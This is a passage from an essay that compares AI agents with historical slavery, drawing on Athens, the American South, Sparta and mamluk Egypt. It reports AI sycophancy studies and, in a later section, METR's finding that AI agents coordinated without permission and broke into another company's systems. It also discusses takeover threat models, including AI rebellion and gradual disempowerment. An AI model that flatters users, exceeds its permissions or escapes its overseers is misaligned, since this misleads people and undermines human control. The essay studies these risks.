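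Cato's objection was snobbish, but there is a real problem behind it. A teacher sometimes has to overrule the student, and Chilo could do that only if Cato gave him authority over the boy. A school can likewise let an AI tutor withhold answers, because the school, not the student, decides how the tutor behaves. An adult who pays for his own assistant has nobody above him to give it that authority. He can tell it to teach him, but when he is tired or has a deadline, he can tell it to write the report instead, and an obedient assistant will do so.

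Developers could make teaching the default and let users turn it off. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose AI feedback that strengthens people's memory and reasoning, and assistants that sometimes encourage people to work without them. They doubt that companies will do much of this on their own, because a company earns more when people use its product more. Their keyword search of the titles and abstracts of some 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found none about deskilling. Such a search can miss papers that use other words, and researchers in education and human-computer interaction were already running experiments on deskilling. Still, model developers seem to have spent far more effort on making models answer well than on deciding when they shouldn't answer.

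## Political participation and the habit of command

People who direct AI agents get little practice at persuasion, which citizens of a democracy constantly need. Slavery's defenders claimed that it made slaveholders better citizens by giving them time for public life. Its critics, some of them slaveholders themselves, answered that a man who spends his days giving orders learns to be a tyrant.

### Leisure for politics

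Aristotle thought people needed leisure both to become good and to govern, so the citizens of his ideal city don't farm, trade or practice a craft. He preferred that slaves work the land. In the *Politics*, he remarked that masters who could afford a steward had him manage the slaves and spent their own time on philosophy or politics.

In a 2021 talk, the political theorist Josiah Ober explained why Aristotle invented "natural slaves." Aristotle believed that a life of taking orders damages a person's ability to reason with others about the common good. But somebody had to do the menial work, and a city could assign it without harming anyone only if some people lacked that ability from birth. No such people existed, and Aristotle admitted that nobody could identify a natural slave by looking.

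Southern politicians adapted the argument. In 1858 James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the US Senate that every society needs a class to do its drudgery, and compared that class to the mudsill, the lowest beam of a house. He said the North had such a class too, but unlike enslaved people, its members could vote, and because they were the majority, they might one day take over. John C. Calhoun, also of South Carolina, had told the Senate in 1848 that the South was divided into white and black rather than rich and poor, and that all whites belonged to "the upper class." Tocqueville had likewise called white Southerners "an aristocratic body," though he said they spent most of their leisure on sport.

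Unlike Hammond and Calhoun, who were defending their own property, Moses Finley had no stake in slavery when he wrote in *Was Greek Civilization Based on Slave Labour?* (1959) that freedom and slavery had advanced "hand in hand" in Greece. Around 594 BC, the lawgiver Solon stopped Athenian creditors from enslaving fellow citizens who couldn't pay their debts. Landowners who could no longer force poor Athenians to work for them bought foreign slaves instead. On this account, slavery could help a poor citizen even if it gave him no leisure, because the rich could exploit foreigners instead of him.

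### How many Athenians needed slaves?

If ordinary Athenians had time for politics only because slaves did their work, most of them must have owned at least one slave. Nobody knows whether they did, and even estimates of the enslaved population range from about 50,000 to 200,000 (Ismard 2014, *The Single Body of the City*).

Michael Jameson (1977) argued in *Agriculture and Slavery in Classical Athens* that a farmer who also fought in the infantry and took part in politics usually needed a slave or two. Ellen Meiksins Wood disagreed in *Peasant-Citizen and Slave* (1988). She thought that most slaves worked in the mines and in wealthy households, and that a typical farm was too small to keep another adult busy all year. In her view, Athenian farmers had time for politics because they paid no rent to a lord and little tax to the state, whereas most peasants in history have had to grow a surplus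 for somebody else.

The political calendar partly supports Wood. In the fourth century BC the Assembly, which any citizen could attend, met about 40 times a year. A farmer could go to many meetings without a slave to replace him, especially in the slack months, and the city paid him for attending. The Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business, took much more time. Its members served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. Over 30 years the city had to fill 15,000 places, which required at least 7,500 different men. The few hundred richest families couldn't have supplied them, so many citizens of modest means must have served.

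Slavery could still have helped citizens who owned nobody. Enslaved miners dug the silver that paid for much of the Athenian fleet, and poor citizens earned wages as rowers. Rich men who led the debates in the Assembly certainly lived on the work of slaves. But the evidence doesn't show that most voters did, and leisure alone didn't produce democracy anywhere. Corinth also had many slaves, but a small group of wealthy men governed it for most of the classical period.

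### Experts who could not vote

The clearest connection between slavery and Athenian democracy was the city's use of enslaved experts, which had little to do with leisure. Athenians chose most officials by lot for a single year, so a new treasurer might never have kept an account before. Ismard argues that the city solved this problem by buying experts, called *dēmosioi* (public slaves), who stayed at their posts while the citizens above them changed every year. Hunt (2016) reports Ismard's estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 public slaves for 30,000 to 40,000 male citizens in *Paulin Ismard*, a review of Ismard's book on these slaves.

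Public slaves ran the city's archive, kept inventories of temple treasures, organized the lottery that assigned jurors to courts, and counted the jurors' votes. Several hundred served as a police force. Under a law of 375 BC, one slave sat in the marketplace and another at the port to test silver coins. A merchant who doubted a coin took it to the tester. If it was false, the tester cut it in half and gave it to a temple. His decision was final. The same law prescribed fifty lashes for a tester who neglected his duty.

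Even that much authority over money did not give a public slave political power, because Athenians distinguished technical questions from political ones. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates observes that the Assembly listens to shipwrights about ships and shouts down anyone else, but lets a smith or a shoemaker speak about how to govern. Protagoras defends this practice by saying that the gods gave everyone a share of justice. On that view, knowing where to find a decree in the archive gave a man no better claim to decide the content of the next one. A public slave could not speak in the Assembly or vote, which were the things that counted in politics.

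The experts also helped citizens control their officials. When a general went on campaign, a public slave recorded what he spent, and the general had to present his accounts when he returned. Suppose he said he had spent ten talents of silver on pay, and the slave's record showed eight. The citizens who judged him didn't need to be accountants to ask about the other two. They had to decide whether to believe his explanation, and many had practice at that from serving on juries or the Council.

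Ismard concludes that Athenians used slaves as experts to prevent any group of citizens from gaining power through expertise. Hunt thinks Ismard draws the contrast with modern politics too sharply, because the statesman Pericles also impressed the Assembly with his knowledge of the city's finances. War was another exception, since Athenians elected their generals instead of drawing lots, and they reelected Pericles year after year. A democracy can also get continuity without slaves, as modern governments do from civil servants who are free and can vote. But the Athenian arrangement is good evidence that citizens can hand over a great deal of technical work and still govern, provided they keep making the decisions.

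### Jefferson on the masters' children

In Query XVIII of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, written in the early 1780s, Thomas Jefferson argued that slavery corrupted the citizens who grew up with it. He wrote that every dealing between master and slave involved violent passion and despotism on one side and degrading submission on the other. Children watched their parents rage at slaves and then treated slave children the same way. A child "nursed, educated, and daily exercised in tyranny" would bear its marks for life, and only a prodigy could keep his manners and morals intact. Jefferson thought that a parent who felt no pity for a slave should at least control himself in front of his child, but that few did.

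Jefferson knew these households well, since he grew up in one and owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. George Mason, another slaveholder, said at the Constitutional Convention that every master was "born a petty tyrant." Their testimony deserves weight because it went against their interests. But neither man compared slaveholders' children with anyone else's, and spoiled children also mistreated servants and younger siblings in countries without slavery.

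Slaveholding might also have made men more protective of their own freedom. The British politician Edmund Burke told Parliament in 1775 that the southern colonists were prouder and more protective of their liberty than the northern ones because they regarded it as a rank and a privilege. Burke and Jefferson could both be right, because a man who gives orders all day may fiercely resist taking them. That resistance would help him in a rebellion but make him difficult to work with.

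In *The Field of Blood* (2018), the historian Joanne Freeman counts more than 70 violent incidents between members of Congress from 1830 to 1860, with Southerners often the aggressors. In 1856 Representative Preston Brooks of South Carolina beat Senator Charles Sumner of Massachusetts unconscious with a cane over an antislavery speech. This seems to fit Jefferson's warning that slaveholders' children learned to imitate their parents' rage, but Freeman shows that Southerners also used threats deliberately to keep opponents of slavery quiet. Brooks's voters reelected him and admirers sent him new canes, so the attack did little harm to his political career.

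### White Southerners as citizens

Slavery may have made white Southerners less capable of self-government by limiting their schooling. Fewer of their children attended school than in the North. In the 1850 census, about a fifth of native white adults in the slave states couldn't read or write, compared with about 3 percent in the Middle Atlantic states and less than 1 percent in New England. Illiterate voters had to rely on what speakers and neighbors told them. But they were mostly poor people with no school nearby, and few of them commanded slaves, so the habit of command doesn't explain their illiteracy.

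Participation in the 1840 presidential election ranged from very high to very low across the slave states. Richard McCormick (1960), in *New Perspectives on Jacksonian Politics*, calculated that almost nine in ten eligible men voted in Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi and Tennessee, compared with fewer than eight in ten in New York and about two-thirds in Massachusetts. Turnout was only 55 percent in Virginia, and in South Carolina the legislature chose the presidential electors without a popular vote.

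Southern leaders were successful politicians too. James McPherson notes in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988) that a slaveholding Southerner was president for 49 of the 72 years before the Civil War. The Constitution helped them by counting three-fifths of the slaves in allotting House seats and electoral votes, but they also had to build parties and win over Northerners. They couldn't have held power for so long without knowing how to bargain and persuade.

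Slaveholders succeeded at the top of politics while government at home remained weak. In *American Taxation, American Slavery* (2006), the historian Robin Einhorn traces this weakness to slaveholders' fear of majorities. Colonial towns in Massachusetts elected assessors, who valued each household's property and had to defend their figures to their neighbors. Virginia relied heavily on taxes that charged the same amount for every worker, and its voters didn't elect their county courts until the 1850s. Einhorn argues that slaveholders preferred simple taxes and unelected officials because a serious public debate about taxes would have raised the question of how much to tax slaves, which could easily have led to the question of whether slavery should exist.

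When more poor whites got the vote, slaveholders wrote limits on taxation into state constitutions. Virginia's constitution of 1851 taxed each slave over 12 the same as land worth $300, and exempted younger children. At a tax rate of 0.4 percent, a farmer with land worth $1,000 paid $4 a year, while the owner of a slave worth $1,000 paid $1.20. A legislature elected by a majority who owned no slaves couldn't correct this without changing the constitution.

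Thin settlement may explain part of the pattern, since elected assessors are easier to organize in a compact town than in a county of scattered farms. Slaveholders also still paid most of the South's property taxes. But the distance between farms doesn't explain why a constitution would cap the tax on slaves. Einhorn's explanation accounts for that much better, and it complements Wright's account of why planters opposed public investment.

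Slaveholders went further to prevent debate about slavery itself. In the summer of 1835, the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed large numbers of pamphlets to the South. A mob broke into the Charleston post office, took the pamphlets and burned them. The postmaster general let local postmasters hold back such mail, and in much of the South they did so until the Civil War. From 1836 to 1844, a "gag rule" kept the House of Representatives from discussing antislavery petitions. The University of North Carolina dismissed a chemistry professor, Benjamin Hedrick, in 1856 after he said he would vote for the Republican candidate for president.

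White Southerners had known how to hold this debate. In January 1832, a few months after Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia, the state's House of Delegates openly debated ending slavery for two weeks. Newspapers printed the speeches, and the House voted 73 to 58 against acting. Mastery can't have destroyed in three years the civic skills these men had just shown. The threat to slavery had changed, because a national antislavery movement had formed and slaveholders had more wealth in human beings to protect each year.

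Slaveholders' defense of their property therefore explains the Southern record much better than a lack of civic skill does. They governed badly where good government endangered that property but were otherwise quite skillful. Jefferson may have been right about their tempers, but most of the damage to Southern democracy would have occurred even if every planter had been calm.

### Obedient labor without a cause

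An AI agent has no vote and isn't a person whom neighbors might free, so a firm that rents agents lacks the main motive for the Southern censorship. The owners of AI companies may still fear that voters will tax or regulate them, as rich people do in any democracy, and they can lobby against taxes and regulation. But they don't need to forbid debate about their right to their property, and anyone with a subscription gets some of the benefits of ownership.

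That could change if AI systems gained moral or legal claims. Ober wants machines to take the place of Aristotle's natural slaves, with an intelligence that permanent obedience doesn't harm. He accepts that a machine with truly human intelligence would raise the same moral problem as a human slave. If evidence appeared that AI systems had such intelligence, a developer selling billions of dollars of obedient labor would have a strong reason to dispute it, and so might millions of customers who relied on cheap agents. This could distort public debate even if nobody were cruel, since many slaveholders also thought of themselves as kind.

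The Athenian archive is a closer parallel to current AI than the Southern post office. A city council that changes every few years could use agents as Athens used its public slaves, to remember procedures, keep accounts and check what officials report. But Athens owned its slaves, and Ismard notes that Greek cities usually bought them on the market and avoided any who had belonged to a local master, because old ties might lead them to serve someone other than the city. A council that rents an agent can't take that precaution, since the developer still controls the model and may have business before the council.

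Agents also wouldn't give citizens a reason to attend the meetings. Americans already have about five hours of leisure a day, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and spend about half of it watching television. Athens paid people to take part and gave thousands of them an office in which their decisions counted, rather than relying on leisure.

### AI that takes its user's side

Jefferson's mechanism could work even if people had no interest to defend. A slaveholder's child could shout at an adult who didn't dare answer back. AI assistants don't answer back much either, and many go beyond obedience by telling users they are right, which researchers call sycophancy.

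In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is in AI models and how it affects people. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and found that the models approved of what the user had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

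In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier draft, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), half used a version instructed to treat their behavior as justified, and half used one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Those with the flattering version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again for such questions.

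In other experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, read a single reply and wrote a letter to the other person. Those who read a flattering reply admitted fault or apologized much less often. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no significant difference to its effect on their judgment, so the harm comes from the flattery, not from any special power of machines. A slaveholder's guests could have flattered him just as effectively, but AI can flatter a billion people at any hour.

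Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot in these experiments, so the gap between the groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. In the conversations about real conflicts, willingness to make repairs differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. If people who had used no AI would have scored halfway between the two groups, flattery lowered willingness by only about a quarter of a point. The "dependence" in the title refers only to what people said after one session about their trust and their plans.

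A longer study with a neutral comparison found a different kind of harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,364 people either use no AI or discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They had also become nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as before, and their intellectual humility (readiness to admit they might be wrong) was no lower.

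In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than users who talked to a neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot, which pushed people to apologize. That would be encouraging, because it would mean an AI can make people more willing to admit fault. But users may not choose a critical chatbot. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 55 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They may also not realize they are choosing flattery. Research reviewed in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that users are unlikely to notice it.

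None of these experiments tested the habit of command, because the participants were asking for advice, not giving orders. Someone who orders an agent to write code may also hardly notice its manners. A small study of children comes closer to Jefferson's worry. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues (2021) had children talk to an animated character that sometimes spoke very slowly, and taught them to speed it up by saying "bungo." When a parent later spoke slowly, most of the children tried the word, often as a joke, but few tried it on a researcher they hardly knew. The children did imitate at home what had worked on the machine, as Jefferson would have expected, but they also recognized which people they could tease.

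A slaveholder's child had less reason to learn that difference, because he practiced on human beings and the law let him treat them as if they weren't. He also learned to ignore their suffering, which users of AI agents don't learn if the agents don't suffer. A narrower part of Jefferson's argument plausibly carries over, which is that people who get used to instant agreement may find equals tiresome. The three-week study shows a small effect of this kind in private life. We don't know whether it makes anyone a worse juror, council member or voter.

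### Voters who ask AI

Few Americans relied on AI for the midterm elections of November 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. Twenty-one percent said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, 12 percent to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to decide whom to vote for.

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the chatbots' answers about the practical side of voting were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards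 may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

If the 12 percent who asked AI how to vote had each asked one question and got a wrong answer 14 percent of the time, about 1.7 percent of adults would have been misinformed. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because people ask several questions and don't use the seven chatbots equally. The error rates also don't show that anyone missed the election. Some voters check dates with their county, and without AI, others might have asked a friend who was also wrong or not asked at all. Neither the survey nor the test followed voters over time, so they can't show that using AI makes people worse at politics.

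The 10 percent who wanted help choosing a candidate raise a different problem. How to register has a correct answer, like whether a coin is silver, but whom to vote for is the kind of question Athenians kept for themselves. Public slaves counted the jurors' votes but didn't advise the jurors how to cast them. A chatbot can explain how to register and recommend a candidate in the same conversation. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research by Schoenegger and colleagues in which chatbots often changed people's minds on political issues more effectively than professional debaters who were paid to win.

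A voter can ask a chatbot for advice and still make the decision herself. If she has it explain the arguments for and against a ballot measure, and then argues with the explanation, she may understand the measure better than someone who reads a campaign leaflet. A voter who asks only for a candidate's name gets no practice in weighing arguments. She is also less able to catch a mistake, because no office can tell her whether the chatbot named the right candidate, the way the county can confirm a deadline.

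## Dependence on servants, and servants who take power

A voter who asks a chatbot to pick a candidate can go back to choosing for herself at the next election. Slaveholders couldn't so easily stop relying on the people who served them. They needed the work, as a cotton planter needed pickers at harvest, and they needed force to keep their workers from leaving or rebelling. Some rulers trained slaves as soldiers and relied on them so heavily that the slaves could take power.

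An owner could have one of these problems without the others. Sabinus couldn't quote Homer without his slaves' help, but they were no danger to him. The Spartans lived in fear of the helots who farmed their land. A sultan of Egypt trusted his slave soldiers more than his relatives. They served him well for the rest of his life, but killed his son after he died.

### Hegel's argument against mastery

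The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that being a master is self-defeating. He imagined two people who each want to be certain of their own freedom and need the other to acknowledge it. They fight, but if one kills the other, the winner has nobody to acknowledge him. Instead, the loser gives up because he is afraid of death, and becomes the winner's slave.

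The slave now acknowledges the master and works for him, which seems to be what the master wanted. But the master depends on the slave to produce what he eats and uses, and without a slave he wouldn't be a master at all. The slave's acknowledgment also means little to him, because he doesn't regard the slave as an equal. Meanwhile, the slave learns to shape the world through his own work, which the master doesn't.

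*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), a philosophy paper for the Aristotelian Society in London, disputes almost every step of this argument. A man who throws litter into someone's garden depends on the gardener in the sense that he needs a garden to throw it into, but that gives the gardener no power over him. A master depends on having a slave in the same trivial way. He depends more seriously on the slave's work, though he might be able to do that work himself and prefer not to.

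Hegel also assumed that the master wants respect from an equal. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist and anticolonial writer from Martinique, replied in 1952 that the real master laughs at the slave's opinion and wants only his work. The philosopher Allen Wood has pointed out that a master who does want respect can get it from other masters. The paper's main objection is that Hegel's argument leaves out what is wrong with mastery, since dominating people is wrong even if the master enjoys it and loses nothing.

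History mostly supports these objections. Slaveholders in Athens and South Carolina respected one another and showed little sign of finding mastery unsatisfying. Fanon's point applies even better to a firm that rents AI agents to process invoices and doesn't seek their approval. Hegel's point about respect is more relevant to people who go to a chatbot for approval. Praise from a chatbot that would praise anyone gives them no reason to think well of themselves. For other owners, the serious part of Hegel's argument is their dependence on the work. How much that matters depends on what they could do without it.

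Coeckelbergh (2015), in *The tragedy of the master*, applies Hegel's argument to automation. He thinks the bigger problem is that people will remain masters of machines, rather than the old worry that machines will enslave them. People become vulnerable because they depend on machines, and alienated because machines do the work that once connected them to the physical world. They also risk becoming automated themselves. He thinks repairing a machine restores the connection, but supervising one doesn't. A surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot also keeps more of it than one who leaves the whole operation to a machine.

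Coeckelbergh then questions his own argument, objecting to the description of people and technology as masters and slaves. He still thinks the comparison draws attention to power among people, including who loses a job to automation. That attention is a useful correction to Hegel's story, which has only two characters. A firm that rents an agent also has relationships with the developer that controls the agent and with the workers the firm no longer employs, and either may matter more than its relationship with the software.

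### Sparta's fear of the helots

The Spartans show how relying on force can harm owners. They lived on the produce of the helots, a subjugated Greek population who farmed Laconia and Messenia in southern Greece.

Nobody knows how many helots there were. In *Helot Numbers*, Scheidel estimates how many the land could have fed in the early fifth century BC, when there were about 8,000 to 9,000 Spartan men, or some 30,000 Spartans with their families. His lowest estimate assumes 115,000 hectares of farmland, half of it fallow each year, and 650 kilograms of barley from each planted hectare. That leaves about 28 million kilograms after seed and spoilage. If the Spartans used 11 million, the rest could have fed some 69,000 helots at 241 kilograms each. With more land, better harvests and a poorer diet, the figure rises to about 219,000. These totals imply perhaps two to seven helots for every Spartan,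 and Scheidel thinks they are probably maximums.

Every year, Sparta's chief officials formally declared war on the helots, which meant that a Spartan could kill a helot without legal penalty or religious guilt. Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, thinks this practice may be unique in human history. In 421 BC Sparta also signed a treaty in which Athens promised to help if the slaves revolted.

Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that most Spartan institutions existed mainly to guard against the helots. He also describes how the Spartans invited the helots who had served them best in war to claim their freedom, chose about 2,000 of them, and secretly killed them. The Spartans reasoned that the first to claim freedom would be the most likely to rebel. Paradiso (2017) calls the episode "a perfect story of both suspicion and fear," though some historians doubt that it happened.

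The historian Michael Whitby doubts that fear of the helots controlled Spartan policy. According to Bloomsbury's *The Social Structure of Sparta*, one of his reasons is that Herodotus never mentions this fear when he discusses how slow the Spartans were to act. The treaty is harder to reconcile with Whitby's view, because Sparta had been at war with Athens until that year and wouldn't have admitted such a weakness unless it took the danger seriously.

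Meanwhile, the number of full citizens collapsed. Kulesza (2002), in *Spartańska oliganthropia*, puts it at 8,000 in 480 BC, about 3,500 in the 420s, 2,500 in the 390s and 1,500 in the late 370s. By Aristotle's time there were fewer than 1,000. Assuming a constant 30,000 able-bodied helot men, near the middle of Scheidel's range, there were fewer than four per citizen in 480 BC and twenty in the late 370s.

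In 371 BC a Theban army defeated the Spartans at Leuctra. *Spartans and Perioikoi* (Hawkins 2011) reports that only 700 of the roughly 2,500 men in Sparta's main divisions there were full citizens. Hawkins argues that most of the others were Spartans who had lost their full rights, while other historians think they came from nearby towns under Spartan control. In the winter of 370–369 BC, the Thebans invaded and freed the helots of Messenia, so Sparta lost much of its labor at once. It never regained its power.

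### Why Sparta didn't recover

Fear of the helots didn't obviously cause the shortage of citizens. To remain a citizen, a Spartan had to contribute food every month to a common mess, and the food came from land that helots farmed. If a family had enough land for two contributions, two sons could split it and both qualify. Three sons who split it equally would each have enough for only two-thirds of a contribution, so none would qualify. Aristotle blamed the shortage on policies that encouraged large families and on the amount of land women owned. Some modern historians think wealthy families instead had fewer children to keep their estates together.

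Doran, in *Demographic Fluctuation and Institutional Response in Sparta*, thinks these explanations neglect the Spartans' unusual reproductive customs, which made it hard for the population to recover after a severe earthquake in the 460s. Many helots rebelled after the earthquake and fought the Spartans for years, which made the disaster worse. But the rules about land and food could have reduced the number of citizens even if the helots had been content.

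The Spartans could see the decline, which Bret Devereaux calls catastrophic in ACOUP's *Collections* (2019), a series on his history blog. He asks why the government didn't respond effectively. It could have given land to poorer Spartans or lowered the food requirement, but the men who governed still had their land. Instead, it filled the army with people it had excluded from citizenship. In 424 BC it sent 700 helots to fight in northern Greece and later freed them. Doran argues that the shortage of citizens gave more power to groups that Sparta had traditionally suppressed. In the third century BC, King Agis tried to redistribute land, and his opponents executed him. King Cleomenes succeeded for a few years, until a Macedonian army defeated him.

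### Slave soldiers who took Egypt

Muslim rulers had used enslaved soldiers, called mamluks, since the ninth century. Traders bought non-Muslim boys from abroad, many of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The boys converted to Islam and trained for years in riding and fighting, and their master usually freed them when they finished. They had no local relatives and owed him their careers. A mamluk's sons, born free and Muslim, couldn't normally join the same ranks, and the state took back his land when he died, so in theory no mamluk family could accumulate power.

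Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought mamluks in large numbers. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Seventh Crusade*, he relied on a regiment of them, the Bahris, to enforce his will while he struggled with rivals, including princes of his own dynasty. He was dying when King Louis IX of France invaded in 1249. His wife, Shajar al-Durr, herself a former slave, concealed his death while the war went on. The Bahris helped to defeat the crusaders, and the Egyptians captured Louis.

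The sultan's son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* describes how he favored his own mamluks over the Bahris, who killed him on May 2, 1250. The Bahris put Shajar al-Durr on the throne, replaced her with a mamluk commander, and for a time kept a child from the old dynasty as a nominal sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt for 267 years, until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

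El-Merheb (2024), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, argues that Louis's refusal to make peace gave the mamluks repeated opportunities to present themselves as Egypt's protectors. They were good at protecting it. The dynasty's hereditary commanders had failed to stop Louis, while the mamluks defeated a Mongol army in Palestine in 1260. Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities of its time, so the coup was a disaster for the old ruling family but not necessarily for other Egyptians.

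The story resembles a common fear about AI. Al-Salih trained servants for loyalty from boyhood and let the state depend on them, and they took over during a crisis. The training did make the Bahris loyal to him, the man who had bought and freed them. They fought for him while he lived and kept fighting after he died, but their loyalty didn't extend to whoever inherited his throne. A developer that trains AI to obey has to decide whom the AI should obey after a merger, a power struggle inside the company, or a government takeover.

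The Bahris were also hard to replace, because Turanshah needed soldiers and had none clearly better. After the coup, mamluk commanders bought and trained the next generation of mamluks, so they controlled the supply of Egypt's best soldiers. AI systems that trained their successors with little human checking would have a similar advantage, and people might never be able to correct a mistake in the original training.

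But the mamluks wanted land, rank and safety, as other people do, and an AI system might want none of these unless its training had produced such desires. Slave armies also didn't always replace their masters. The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' enslaved infantry, deposed several sultans and killed Osman II in 1622, but the dynasty survived, and Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826.

### Armies that let rulers stop bargaining

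Slave soldiers could do political harm even when they stayed loyal. A medieval European king got much of his army from nobles who held land in return for military service, so he had to bargain with them. Blaydes and Chaney (2013) argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* that sultans who imported slave soldiers had less need to bargain with local elites. Those elites therefore had trouble forcing the ruler to accept limits like those English barons won in Magna Carta in 1215.

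The lack of such limits generally didn't make sultans safer. Blaydes and Chaney found that rulers in western Europe and the Islamic world reigned for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but that Christian kings' reigns later grew longer relative to those of Muslim sultans. They attribute the difference to the limits on European kings. A noble who could negotiate with the king plausibly had less need to kill him. Mamluk Egypt had 47 sultans in 267 years, an average of 5.7 years each, while England had 13 kings over the same period.

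Other differences between the regions probably contributed. European kingdoms increasingly let the eldest son inherit, while many Muslim dynasties had no fixed rule, so a sultan's death could start a fight among his brothers. Mamluk Egypt is also an extreme case, because its soldiers competed for the throne themselves. They also competed for land. In a separate paper on land rights, Blaydes argues that a ruling group has difficulty controlling land collectively when its members want their own property. She attributes the sultanate's fall partly to a shrinking tax base.

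A ruler with a perfectly obedient AI army would have even less reason to bargain than a sultan did, because he wouldn't need his subjects as soldiers or have to fear the soldiers he had. He would be safer than any sultan, but he would also lose two of the main reasons rulers have had to listen to anyone else.

### When the supplier withdraws the labor

If AI stays obedient, its owners don't have to spend their lives training to put down a revolt, as the Spartans did, and being outnumbered by copies of a model doesn't endanger them. But they still need the AI's work, and most of them get it from a few suppliers.

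The company that supplies obedient agents can withdraw them, even though the agents themselves can't go on strike. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that leading AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country, or harm a firm they disliked by denying it access. He adds that this power depends on how easily other companies can catch up.

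Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year before paying for AI agents, and would earn $2 million without them. If only one supplier has good enough agents, it can raise its price until it takes almost all of the $8 million difference. If a second supplier offers equally good agents for $1 million a year and switching costs $500,000, the first can't charge much more than $1.5 million in the first year. The firm needs the agents' work as much as before, but neither supplier has much power over the firm.

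Italy provided an early test of what happens when people lose access to ChatGPT. On March 31, 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. In their first paper, which used data on more than 8,000 people, they found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. The use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions also rose in Italy.

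A later version of the study covered more than 36,000 people and had more mixed results. For a short time, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Dependence on ChatGPT was evidently still shallow, as it was only four months old. A firm that has since handed whole projects to agents would probably struggle much more if it lost access to them, especially if its staff had lost the skills to do the work themselves.

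The customer support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also coped well when their AI assistant failed, but those failures were short and affected one company. A failure of ordinary software shows what can happen when many organizations rely on the same supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals, banks and airlines were disrupted at the same time, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand, so the disruption continued after CrowdStrike fixed the update.

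Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 was closer to what Carvalho describes than CrowdStrike's accidental failure was, because someone decided to cut off access, although the pressure reportedly came from government. A firm can prepare for such a decision by keeping a second supplier or a downloadable model. A country whose only good suppliers are foreign has fewer options, since another government could restrict all those suppliers at once.

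### When the AI stops obeying

If AI doesn't stay obedient, Egypt is a more useful comparison than an outage. The research group METR found that AI agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 coordinated without permission and broke into another company's systems.

Cartledge stresses that the helots were one subjugated population rather than a collection of separate slaves, which made a common revolt possible. Copies of a single AI model have even more in common. If one has a reason to disobey, the others may well have the same reason. A developer can keep them from communicating, but they might still make the same choice independently.

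Some people argue that giving advanced AI systems legal rights would make them safer, because a system that could own property and pursue its aims lawfully would have less to gain from rebelling. The mamluks had already received freedom and land when they took power, so these rewards didn't prevent a coup. But they killed Turanshah when he seemed likely to take away their position, and they might have left a more generous heir alone. Rights could reduce an AI system's motive to rebel, but they could also give it more resources if it rebelled anyway.

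### Losing control without a revolt

People could also lose control to AI that never rebels. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less money and leverage to make demands.

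The intelligence curse is the economic part of this argument, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture and law. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even when it had hardly any human followers left. AI might also write laws so complicated that citizens would need AI to understand them.

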